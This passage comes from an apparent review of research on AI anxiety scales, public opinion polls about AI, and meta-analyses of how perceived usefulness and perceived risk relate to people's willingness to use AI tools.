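The wording factor is awkward because it has nothing to do with AI. It may partly reflect careless answering, since people who agree with every statement contradict themselves when some are reversed. On the platform that supplied most of the recruits, 42 percent failed an attention check. Juranek and Pochwatko excluded them, but the average respondent still answered more than 50 items in under seven minutes.

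Krägeloh and colleagues had similar trouble with their 96 candidate statements about AI. They reversed the scores of the negative statements, analysed all 96 together and removed the worst-fitting ones step by step. The 14 that remained were all positive. The researchers took this as a sign that positive or negative wording was affecting the results, and created separate scores for positive and negative attitudes.

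### Scales that share a name

Several different questionnaires share the abbreviation "AIAS". *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak, 2025) uses the name and abbreviation for a new questionnaire for academics who use AI in their writing. Like Wang and Wang's scale, it has four dimensions, but these are inaccurate AI output, accidental plagiarism, lack of guidelines from one's institution and loss of research skills. The developers tested it on 219 faculty members and graduate students at Taif University in Saudi Arabia. A biologist who fears that a chatbot will invent references could score high on this scale and low on Wang and Wang's.

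Maksimenko and colleagues (2026) adapted the Saudi scale for 521 Russian students in *Тревожность относительно искусственного интеллекта в образовательной среде* ("Anxiety about artificial intelligence in the educational environment"). They found five factors; the extra one was loss of motivation. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) presents another "AI Anxiety Scale". It also has five factors, including concern about jobs, privacy and AI consciousness.

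Of the scales that share the name AIAS, the AIAS-4 is the most misleading, because its second "A" stands for "attitude" and a high score means a favourable view of AI. Its four items cover, for instance, whether AI will improve the respondent's life and work. Juranek and Pochwatko gave the same people both the AIAS-4 and Wang and Wang's AIAS, and the scores correlated at −0.55. A reviewer who confused the two scales could wrongly report that anxious people are the most willing to use AI.

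The names of scales and dimensions can mislead in other ways. According to Krägeloh and colleagues, three of the five items in the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) measure fear, including fear that AI will destroy humankind. Uğur and Dursun use the same term as the AIAS dimension, "sociotechnical blindness", but define it as the belief that other people overlook AI's effects on society.

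| Scale | Items | Dimensions | Sample | No dimension for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS) | 21 | 4 | 301 in Taiwan | Privacy, bias, lack of transparency |
| AI Anxiety Questionnaire | 23 | 8 (7 in Bosnia and Herzegovina) | 494 in China; 319 in Bosnia and Herzegovina | Humanoid robots |
| Nine-dimension questionnaire | 63 | 9, of which 2 are not anxieties | 1,151 in Türkiye | Lack of transparency |
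| Threats of AI Scale | 12 per field | 4 (1 in China) | 891; 654 and 1,483 in China | Learning to use AI |
| ATTARI-12 | 12 | 1 intended | 332 in Poland | Particular fears |
| AIAS-4 | 4 | 1 | 332 in Poland | Anxiety |
| AI Attitudes Inventory | 16 | 2 | 604 in the United States | Anxiety, by design |

### Does the AIAS work the same way everywhere?

Few studies have run confirmatory tests of Wang and Wang's full scale, and their results are moderately encouraging. *Factorial Validity and Psychometric Properties of the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Questionnaire* (Alikhani, MiezaHosseini and Sarkeshikiyan, 2026) tested a Persian translation on 400 students in Qom, Iran. It reports a CFI of 0.938 and an RMSEA of 0.05, although its other figures imply an RMSEA of about 0.07, which is still acceptable. The Chinese version in *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety,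 and career optimism* fitted slightly less well. Both samples were students, who may divide up their fears differently from working or retired people.

Even when four factors fit acceptably, a simpler structure might too. In Juranek and Pochwatko's Polish sample, scores on job replacement and sociotechnical blindness correlated at 0.78, so the two dimensions shared about 61 percent of their variation. Learning and sociotechnical blindness correlated less strongly, at 0.52. This suggests that fear of having to learn AI is fairly distinct from fear of what AI will do, but that the second fear may have fewer distinct parts than the AIAS measures.

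Dimensions are also more convincing if they relate differently to other traits and attitudes. *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* has some evidence of this from 65 American students. Traits that put people off technology were related to all four kinds of anxiety, while traits that draw people to it were related to only one, "socio-technical illiteracy". In Poland, by contrast, the four AIAS dimensions had similar correlations with attitude to AI, from −0.51 to −0.64.

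To compare anxiety between groups, researchers need evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the scale measures the same thing in the same way in each group. They usually test first whether the items belong to the same factors in every group, and then whether the items have the same loadings. To compare average scores, they also need the items to have the same intercepts, meaning that equally anxious people give the same average answer to an item whichever group they belong to.

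Krägeloh and colleagues removed an item that failed this kind of test. Among people with equally positive attitudes to AI overall, those aged 18 to 35 agreed with it more strongly than those aged 58 or over. If the item had stayed in the scale, part of any difference in scores between young and old would have come from it. Kieslich and colleagues found that their scale worked the same way for lending, recruitment and medicine once they let one intercept vary.

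There is very little evidence of this kind for Wang and Wang's scale. Alikhani and colleagues list no invariance test among their analyses. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* reports that an "AI Anxiety Scale" works the same way for men and women, but this is the five-factor scale of the same name, and a language model simulated the men and women. The spread of the simulated answers also differed from that of real people's answers on all five dimensions.

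Researchers have nevertheless begun to combine AIAS results across groups. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* includes studies that used the 21-item scale and others that used the 16-item version. If nurses in one country score higher than nurses in another, researchers need a test of invariance to tell whether the higher-scoring nurses are more afraid of AI or the translated statements are easier to agree with.

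## How worried is the public about AI, and do worried people use it less?

In 2026, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and fewer than one in ten were more excited than concerned. Worried people use AI less than others, but many of them still use it. Between 2025 and 2026, Americans' use of AI grew while their opinion of it got worse.

These findings come from opinion polls. Unlike most researchers who use the AI Anxiety Scale, pollsters question a random sample of the whole population, so they can estimate how common worry is. But they often ask only about "concern", which could mean anxiety or perceived risk.

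### How worried are Americans?

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In 2021, the figures were 37 and 18 percent.

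Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the figure rose from 38 to 52 percent. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which may partly explain the rise. Since then the figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent.

Answers to other questions have kept getting more negative. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October 2026, and more of them worried that AI was moving too fast (Park, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, 2026). A poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 percent think so (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to protect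 workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Some questions produce much higher figures. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 80 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In a second Quinnipiac poll with the same title (2026), published in September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But nearly half of the 73 percent were only "somewhat" concerned, and the question was about what AI "could potentially" do. A person who thought extinction very unlikely might still be somewhat concerned about it.

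Americans also seem to worry less about their own jobs than about the job market as a whole. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of those with a job were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

### What a middle answer does to the result

Pew lets respondents say they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 percent did so in June. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives and offers no middle option.

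| Poll (2026) | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

The negative shares are nearly the same in both sets of polls, but the positive share is almost four times as high in Quinnipiac's. Negative views therefore appear to outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. If the results differ only because Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, most people who chose that answer in Pew's survey would lean positive when forced to pick. Leaving them out and reporting that 85 percent of people with a clear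 view were concerned would then exaggerate public hostility to AI.

But the wording also differs, because Pew asks how people feel and Quinnipiac asks what they expect. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of the sample and keep everything else the same.

Some people who choose the middle answer do have an opinion. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 80 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned and 35 percent were at least somewhat excited. These add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent must have been both. Such people could score high on the AI Anxiety Scale, and the score wouldn't show that they were also excited.

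When a survey offers a middle answer, a sizeable share of people can still choose the positive one. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 percent expected a negative effect, about a quarter a positive one and about three in ten an equal mixture. More respondents, 40 percent, expected a negative effect on society.

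Roser compared five recent polls based on random samples, including one each from Pew and Quinnipiac, and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five. American opinion clearly leans negative, but any single percentage depends heavily on the question asked.

### How fear varies with AI's task and with country

Opinions also differ widely between uses of AI, which questions about AI in general don't show. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in education, and 27 percent thought it would do more good than harm. For health care, the split was almost even, at 45 to 43 percent.

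*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 publications on public attitudes, found that people are commonly more supportive of AI where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties. Pew found that 60 percent of Americans are uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. But *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) also found that people were generally open to AI doing medical tasks if a human reviewed its work. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool that was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81 percent still wanted to rely on both the tool and a human, and only 3 percent on the tool alone.

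The most detailed international comparison is *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues. They surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, recruited by a panel company to match the population by age and sex. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53).

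To test whether the differences between countries were due to chance, Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial "countries", each made of 500 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. The averages of the real countries varied far more than those of the artificial ones, so chance does not explain the differences. But people in some countries may give higher ratings to everything. Ranking the occupations within each country avoids this problem, because it doesn't compare ratings between countries. AI judges ranked first or second in all 20 countries, and AI journalists ranked last or second to last in 17.

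Dong and colleagues also tested an explanation for people's fear. Participants rated how much each job required eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much AI could ever have them. Fear was about one point lower for each trait on which AI's potential matched or exceeded the requirement. The number of such traits accounted for 0.4 percent of the variation in fear among individuals, but 40 percent of the variation among averages for each occupation in each country. Averaging removes most of the personal differences between people, so what remains is easier to predict. These ratings may therefore help a company guess which jobs people in a given country would least like AI to do, but they barely explain why some people there are more afraid than others.

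Participants also guessed how afraid most people in their country were. They tended to start from their own level of fear and adjust upwards, and most guesses were too high.

People outside the United States also worry about AI. Pew's survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement, and more people expected AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Far more is known about some countries than others. Of the publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28 percent covered the United States, and only about 10 percent compared several countries.

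### Use has grown while views have soured

Quinnipiac asked some of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026, and found that AI use rose even as opinion of AI worsened. If worry kept people away from AI, one might expect use to have fallen.

| Quinnipiac respondents who... | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research topics | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
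| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |

The eleven-point rise in the fourth row overstates the change in opinion. The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, so up to seven of the eleven points could have come from people who had no opinion in 2025. By September 2026, the share expecting more harm was 53 percent, a change well within the margin of error.

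Pew also found that use has grown. About half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, well above the level in the summer of 2024, and the share using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in a year. Pew changed its question in 2026, but this probably didn't cause the increase. The old question counted anyone who had ever used ChatGPT, so it should have produced a higher figure than a question about current use.

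The trend among young people is different. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March. It found that 51 percent used AI at least weekly, about the same as a year earlier. The share who agreed that AI made them anxious also held steady, at 42 percent. But the share who felt excited fell by 14 percentage points to 22 percent, and the share who felt angry rose by nine points to 31 percent. Even daily users were less excited and less hopeful than daily users the year before.

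So a worsening opinion of AI doesn't necessarily mean more anxiety. Gallup asked about anxiety directly, and the worsening it found consisted of less enthusiasm and more anger. Quinnipiac asked about harm, which is closer to perceived risk, and its trend shows perceived risk rising.

### Anxious people use AI less, but most still use it

Gallup also compared the feelings of people who use AI every day with those of people who never do.

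| "Artificial intelligence makes me..." | Daily users | Non-users | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 28% | 60% | 32 |
| Angry | 18% | 59% | 41 |
| Curious | 69% | 28% | 41 |
| Excited | 44% | 4% | 40 |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% | 36 |

People who never used AI were more than twice as likely to be anxious as those who used it daily, a gap of 32 percentage points. The sample included only about 300 non-users and about 350 daily users, so the gap is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, but it is much too large to be due to chance.

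Anxiety nevertheless has the smallest gap of the five feelings. Non-users are also angrier and less curious than daily users, by margins at least as large. Many non-users may be uninterested in AI or disapprove of it, so reading only the first row might overstate the role of fear.

These percentages, combined with Gallup's other figures, show roughly how many anxious young people use AI. Of every 100 young people, 19 never use AI, and about 11 of those 19 (60 percent) are anxious. Since 42 of the 100 are anxious in all, about 31 of the anxious ones use AI at least occasionally. The same calculation for daily use gives the following estimates.

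| | Anxious | Not anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Never use AI | 27% | 13% |
| Use it, but not daily | 58% | 60% |
| Use it daily | 15% | 27% |

Anxious young people are about twice as likely as others never to use AI, and little more than half as likely to use it every day. Still, nearly three-quarters of them use it.

### How both patterns can be true

AI use can rise along with worry, even if worried people always use AI less than others do. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 40 might be worried about AI in the first year and 60 in the second.

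| | Worried people | Worried people who use AI | Calm people | Calm people who use AI | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 10 (25%) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 |
| Year 2 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 |

In both years, worried people are 25 percentage points less likely to use AI than calm people. But in the second year, both groups are more likely to use it, perhaps because employers have added it to office software. The number of worried people and the number of users both rise by 20.

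Worry may even have held use back. If the two groups had kept their first-year rates of use, there would have been 35 users in the second year (15 worried and 20 calm), five fewer than in the first. Wider access more than made up for that loss by adding 25 users. This explanation holds only if worry reduces use, and the table would look the same if using AI reduced worry instead.

Use and worry can both rise even if worry makes people less likely to use AI. A gap in worry between users and non-users also doesn't mean that use will fall if worry spreads. Quinnipiac interviewed different people in 2025 and 2026, so we can't tell from its polls whether the same people became more pessimistic and started using AI.

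### Age, sex and party

Groups that worry more about AI don't always use it less, and young adults are the clearest example. In Pew's February survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and over, yet the under-30s were the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves.

Concern has also risen recently among young people and fallen among people in late middle age. Pew's national figure has hardly changed since 2023, partly because these shifts cancel out.

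| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Women are more worried about AI than men but almost as likely to have used it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned, while 28 percent of women and 26 percent of men had never used AI tools. The difference in use was larger at work, where 28 percent of employed women and 36 percent of employed men used AI.

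Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were nearly even by June 2025, at 50 and 51 percent. A year later, Roser notes, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, fewer Democrats (26 percent) than Republicans (34 percent) had never used AI.

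Differences by income better fit the expectation that worried people use AI less. Among people in households with less than $50,000 a year, 60 percent expected more harm than good from AI and 38 percent had never used it. In households with more than $200,000, the figures were 41 and 7 percent.

Worry doesn't seem to come mainly from unfamiliarity. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. People may misjudge their own knowledge, but this result doesn't fit well with the papers that treat a high sociotechnical blindness score as a sign of ignorance.

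### What non-users give as their reasons

In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they never used chatbots. Pew's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) reports whether these people considered each of five possible reasons Pew listed a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
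| Not interested in using them | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 14% |

Respondents could choose several reasons and chose about three on average. Two of the three most common reasons were the perceived risks that a chatbot will misuse personal information or get things wrong. These risks are fairly specific, so a company could try to address them, for example by storing less data.

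Lack of interest is harder to interpret. A retired man with no task for a chatbot could choose this answer, and so could an illustrator who objects to how companies train AI on artists' work. It could also be a comfortable answer for someone who is frightened of AI and would rather not think about it. The retired man might start using a chatbot if he found it useful, but the illustrator probably wouldn't.

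None of the five reasons was fear of AI or anxiety about it, so the survey can't show how many people avoid chatbots because they are afraid of them. The closest was fear of being judged by other people. Pew also left out job losses, damage to the environment and the worry that relying on AI weakens people's thinking. Some of these may matter a good deal to young non-users. Park found that young adults accounted for much of the rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education in 2026, and eight in ten of the young people in Gallup's survey thought AI tools were likely to make learning harder.

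Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least some people who never use a chatbot must still use AI in this way.

Among non-users, 67 percent said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40 percent who said they were not at all likely to. Only 5 percent said they were very or extremely likely to. Pew could find out how many non-users are afraid by asking about fear directly or letting people explain in their own words, although some would probably prefer to say that they aren't interested.

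## How much do perceived usefulness and perceived risk matter to willingness to use AI?

People who find AI useful are much more willing to use it than people who don't. People who see more risk in it are usually only slightly less willing than others. Non-users may sincerely give a concern as their reason for not using AI even if users share it. In Pew's survey, 79 percent of non-users gave concern about their personal information as a reason for not using chatbots. If 75 percent of users had the same concern, knowing that someone worried about their data would hardly help a researcher guess whether that person used a chatbot.

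### Where the idea of perceived risk comes from

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to study how the public judges the risk of a technology, which an engineer might measure in deaths per year. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on characteristics such as how new or how controllable they were. Factor analysis sorted most of these characteristics into two groups. *Dread risk* covers harm that seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed. *Unknown risk* covers harm that is new, hard to observe, slow to appear or unfamiliar to science. Nuclear power ranked high on both. In general, the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

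An AI that escapes human control would presumably rank high on both factors. A chatbot's mistake in a recipe would rank low on dread, although the cook might not notice it right away.

More often, studies of technology use follow consumer research, which divides perceived risk into *facets* according to what a buyer could lose. For a chatbot, performance risk is the chance that it gives wrong answers, privacy risk is the chance that it leaks what the user typed, and financial risk is the chance that a subscription isn't worth the money. Time risk is the chance that checking the chatbot's work takes longer than doing the work oneself, and social risk is the chance that colleagues think less of people who use it. *Risk it, if you dare* (Schulte, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to generative AI in office work, with privacy and time among the facets.

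A person can avoid most of these losses by not using the chatbot, whereas the harms people dread tend to affect everyone, including people who never use AI. The facets should therefore predict willingness to use AI better than dread does, but many questionnaires combine both kinds of risk in one score.

### Do people who see more benefit see less risk?

Slovic's group also found that people who think a technology has high benefits tend to think it has low risks. This is odd because dangerous technologies often have large benefits, or society wouldn't put up with them. The usual explanation is the *affect heuristic*, in which people judge risks and benefits by their overall feeling about a technology. If the feeling is good, they judge the benefits to be high and the risks to be low.

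An experiment that Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others published in 2000 supports this explanation. Participants who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower afterwards, although the text contained no information about risks. In another experiment, the link between high benefit and low risk was stronger when people had to answer quickly and so had less time to consider the two separately.

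Acceptance models usually treat perceived usefulness and perceived risk as separate causes of intention to use AI. The affect heuristic makes these models harder to interpret, because both ratings may partly reflect one feeling about AI. The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Factors Influencing Public Risk Perception of Emerging Technologies*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), treats perceived benefit and trust as possible influences on perceived risk, while acceptance researchers often model perceived risk as an influence on trust.

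### Health workers and AI that gives medical advice

The meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues allows a direct comparison of usefulness, risk and anxiety. Its 17 studies covered 3,871 health workers and medical students in 18 samples, and about two-thirds of the studies were done in Asia. The table shows how strongly each belief or feeling correlated with the intention to use AI that advises on diagnosis or treatment. The last column gives the squared correlation.

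| Belief or feeling | Samples | People | Correlation with intention | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 1,840 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Usefulness (performance expectancy) | 16 | 3,295 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Social influence | 15 | 3,058 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 1,048 | 0.66 | 44% |
| Positive attitude | 9 | 2,048 | 0.63 | 40% |
| Ease of use (effort expectancy) | 15 | 3,058 | 0.55 | 30% |
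| Personal innovativeness | 5 | 843 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Anxiety | 3 | 391 | −0.41 | 17% |
| Perceived risk | 10 | 2,428 | −0.21 | 4% |

Usefulness accounts for about ten times as much of the variation in intention as perceived risk does. The correlations behind this comparison are slightly higher than those in the raw data because Dingel and colleagues corrected for random error in people's answers, which weakens correlations. The correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' alphas. For example, if both scales have an alpha of 0.89, a correlation of 0.59 becomes 0.66. Without the correction, usefulness accounts for 35 percent of the variation and risk still accounts for about 4 percent.

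The result for anxiety is much less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.98 to 0.15, so the data are compatible with both an almost perfect negative correlation and no correlation. The interval is so wide because only three samples measured anxiety and their results differed. With three samples, the margin of error is 4.3 standard errors, compared with about 2.3 for the ten samples that measured risk. Dingel and colleagues therefore couldn't conclude that anxiety is related to intention, even though their estimate for anxiety is twice as large as the one for risk.

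The shares in the table add up to more than 300 percent because the predictors overlap. A doctor who trusts a system, for example, probably also thinks it is useful and expects her colleagues to approve. Dingel and colleagues therefore used relative weight analysis, which divides the variation that a regression explains among overlapping predictors. The four UTAUT predictors explained 50 percent of the variation in intention, and usefulness accounted for 31 percent of the explained variation, the largest share. In the three models that also included trust, trust accounted for the most, at 29 to 35 percent. Usefulness accounted for 19 to 23 percent, slightly less than facilitating conditions in the two of these models that contained both. Perceived risk accounted for 2 percent and anxiety for 10 percent, but the anxiety figure depends on the same three samples.

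Some of trust's lead may come from the wording of the questions. One trust item in these studies was "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service", which is close to saying that AI is useful. A risk item from another study asked about "malfunction and performance failure", which is nearly the opposite of the trust item. When a model includes both trust and risk, respondents' doubts about accuracy may have lowered their trust scores, so the risk score may add little to the prediction.

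The correlations also vary between settings. Dingel and colleagues estimate that in the middle 80 percent of settings, the true correlation between usefulness and intention lies between 0.50 and 0.82. For risk, the range is −0.45 to 0.02, which means that risk accounts for between almost none and about 20 percent of the variation in intention, depending on the setting. One of the pooled studies found that perceived risk predicted lower intention among doctors such as surgeons and orthopaedists, but not among radiologists and pathologists.

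### Students, and newer meta-analyses

Newer meta-analyses agree that usefulness matters, but they report smaller numbers.

| Meta-analysis | People studied | Kind of figure | Usefulness | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and colleagues | Health workers and medical students | Correlation | 0.66 | −0.21 |
| Diao and colleagues | College students | Correlation, partly estimated from regressions | 0.39 | Not included |
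| *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* | Mostly students and staff | Path coefficient | 0.33 | Not pooled |
| Pham and colleagues | Health workers and students | Path coefficient | 0.31 | −0.08 (not significant) |

*A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 27 studies of tools such as ChatGPT. Attitude had the strongest correlation with intention to use them (0.58), followed by usefulness. The meta-analysis did not include perceived risk. The closest measure was perceived cost, meaning what students feel they would have to give up, which had a weak negative correlation with intention (−0.17).

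The correlation for usefulness is lower among students than among health workers, but this doesn't show that students care less about usefulness. Where a study reported only a regression coefficient, Diao and colleagues estimated the correlation by adding 0.05 to a positive coefficient and leaving a negative one unchanged. This can underestimate the correlation. For example, if usefulness and ease of use each have a coefficient of 0.30 and correlate with each other at 0.60, the correlation between usefulness and intention is 0.30 + (0.60 × 0.30) = 0.48, but the rule gives 0.35.

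*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) covers 119 studies, all published in 2026, of which between 11 and 20 had usable results for each relationship. The average path coefficient from usefulness to intention to use AI was 0.33, compared with 0.21 for both ease of use and social influence. In Chinese samples, usefulness had a weaker link with intention than elsewhere (0.27 versus 0.37), while social influence had a stronger one (0.25 versus 0.17). Results varied so much that for four of the six relationships, a new study could plausibly find no link.

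These path coefficients are smaller than the correlations partly because each is estimated with the other predictors held constant. For the same reason, squaring 0.33 would not give the share of variation that usefulness accounts for.

*The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis to include perceived risk, with 55 samples totalling 32,829 health workers and students. Perceived usefulness had a path to intention to use AI of 0.31, and ease of use had one of 0.18. Both also had indirect effects through trust, of 0.10 and 0.12 respectively. The direct path from perceived risk was −0.08, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.12, which includes zero. These relationships didn't differ significantly between students and practising professionals.

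Pham and colleagues conclude that risk is not an insurmountable barrier and that its link with intention seems to weaken once people trust the technology. They may well be right about the first point, but the interval for risk reaches −0.26, so its effect could be almost as large as that of usefulness. Holding trust constant in a model means comparing people who trust AI equally, which doesn't test whether trust makes people care less about risk. Testing that would require checking whether the link between risk and intention is weaker among more trusting people, or raising some people's trust and seeing whether the link weakens.

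Trust is also central in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 40 studies and found that usefulness was related to acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption*, a meta-analysis, focuses on the older beliefs from the technology acceptance model (TAM), usefulness and ease of use. It finds that both are associated with better attitudes and stronger intentions to use ChatGPT, and that the strength of these associations varies with culture and gender.

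### Asking a chatbot about anaemia or an eating disorder

Most of the pooled studies used volunteers whom researchers could easily reach. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used a better sample in *LLMs for health*. They surveyed 1,388 adults from a Dutch panel that draws households at random from the population register. About 81 percent of the people they invited took part, in September 2025. Of the participants, about 57 percent had used an AI chatbot and 11 percent had never heard of one.

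Beets and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read about either physical or psychological conditions. Each participant read two scenarios, one about a more sensitive condition and one about a less sensitive condition. In one scenario, the participant has anaemia, has just seen a doctor and asks a chatbot some remaining questions. In another, the participant has an eating disorder and photographs a long letter from a psychologist so that the chatbot can summarize it. After each scenario, participants rated the chatbot's benefits (such as answering an unlimited number of questions), ten risks (such as leaking private information), their willingness to use it, and their willingness to give it personal information.

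On five-point scales, participants rated benefits at 3.65 on average and risks almost as high, at 3.54, but their willingness to use the chatbot averaged 2.79, slightly below the midpoint. Willingness was more strongly associated with perceived benefits than with perceived risks. In a model that included both, someone one standard deviation above average in perceived benefits was about half a point more willing (standardised coefficient 0.51), while someone equally far above average in perceived risks was less willing by under a fifth of a point (−0.16).

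The results for giving the chatbot personal information were similar (0.46 for benefits and −0.18 for risks). The risk score covered ten different harms, so worries about privacy made up only part of it. This may be why risk didn't matter more here, even though sharing medical data exposes a person to leaks.

These data show little sign of the affect heuristic. When Beets and colleagues added benefits to the model, the risk coefficient went from −0.14 to −0.16. It would have moved towards zero if people who saw high benefits had also seen low risks, because benefits would have accounted for part of the apparent effect of risk. The change implies a correlation of roughly 0.04 between perceived benefits and perceived risks. Respondents who tend to agree with any statement may have hidden a negative correlation, since agreeing throughout meant reporting both high benefits and high risks. The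 questionnaire also asked people to list benefits and risks before they read the scenarios, which may have encouraged them to think about each separately.

Perceived benefits and risks were almost unrelated, so the squares of their coefficients roughly show how much each contributed. Benefits account for about 26 percent of the variation in willingness and risks for less than 3 percent, close to the ten-to-one ratio among health workers. When the model also included age, education, experience with chatbots and other characteristics, the coefficient for benefits fell to 0.40, while the coefficient for risks hardly changed (−0.14). Some of the apparent effect of benefits may therefore come from experience, since people who had used chatbots saw more benefits in them and were also more willing to use them again.

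Participants were almost as willing to use AI for more sensitive conditions (an average of 2.75) as for less sensitive ones (2.83), and perceived risk didn't differ significantly. Perhaps two effects cancelled out. A person with an eating disorder may have more to lose from a leak, but may also be relieved not to discuss it with another human. The contrast between topics was also weaker than Beets and colleagues intended, because participants considered even the "less sensitive" psychological conditions fairly sensitive.

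Beets and colleagues suggest that benefits matter more than risks because people experience benefits immediately, whereas they may discover that advice was bad only after following it. Some risks, such as damage to the environment, may never affect the user directly. The experiment can't test this explanation because it varied the health topic, not the perceived benefits or risks. Participants also answered all the questions in one sitting, which probably inflated the link between perceived benefits and willingness to use AI.

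### Why studies disagree about risk

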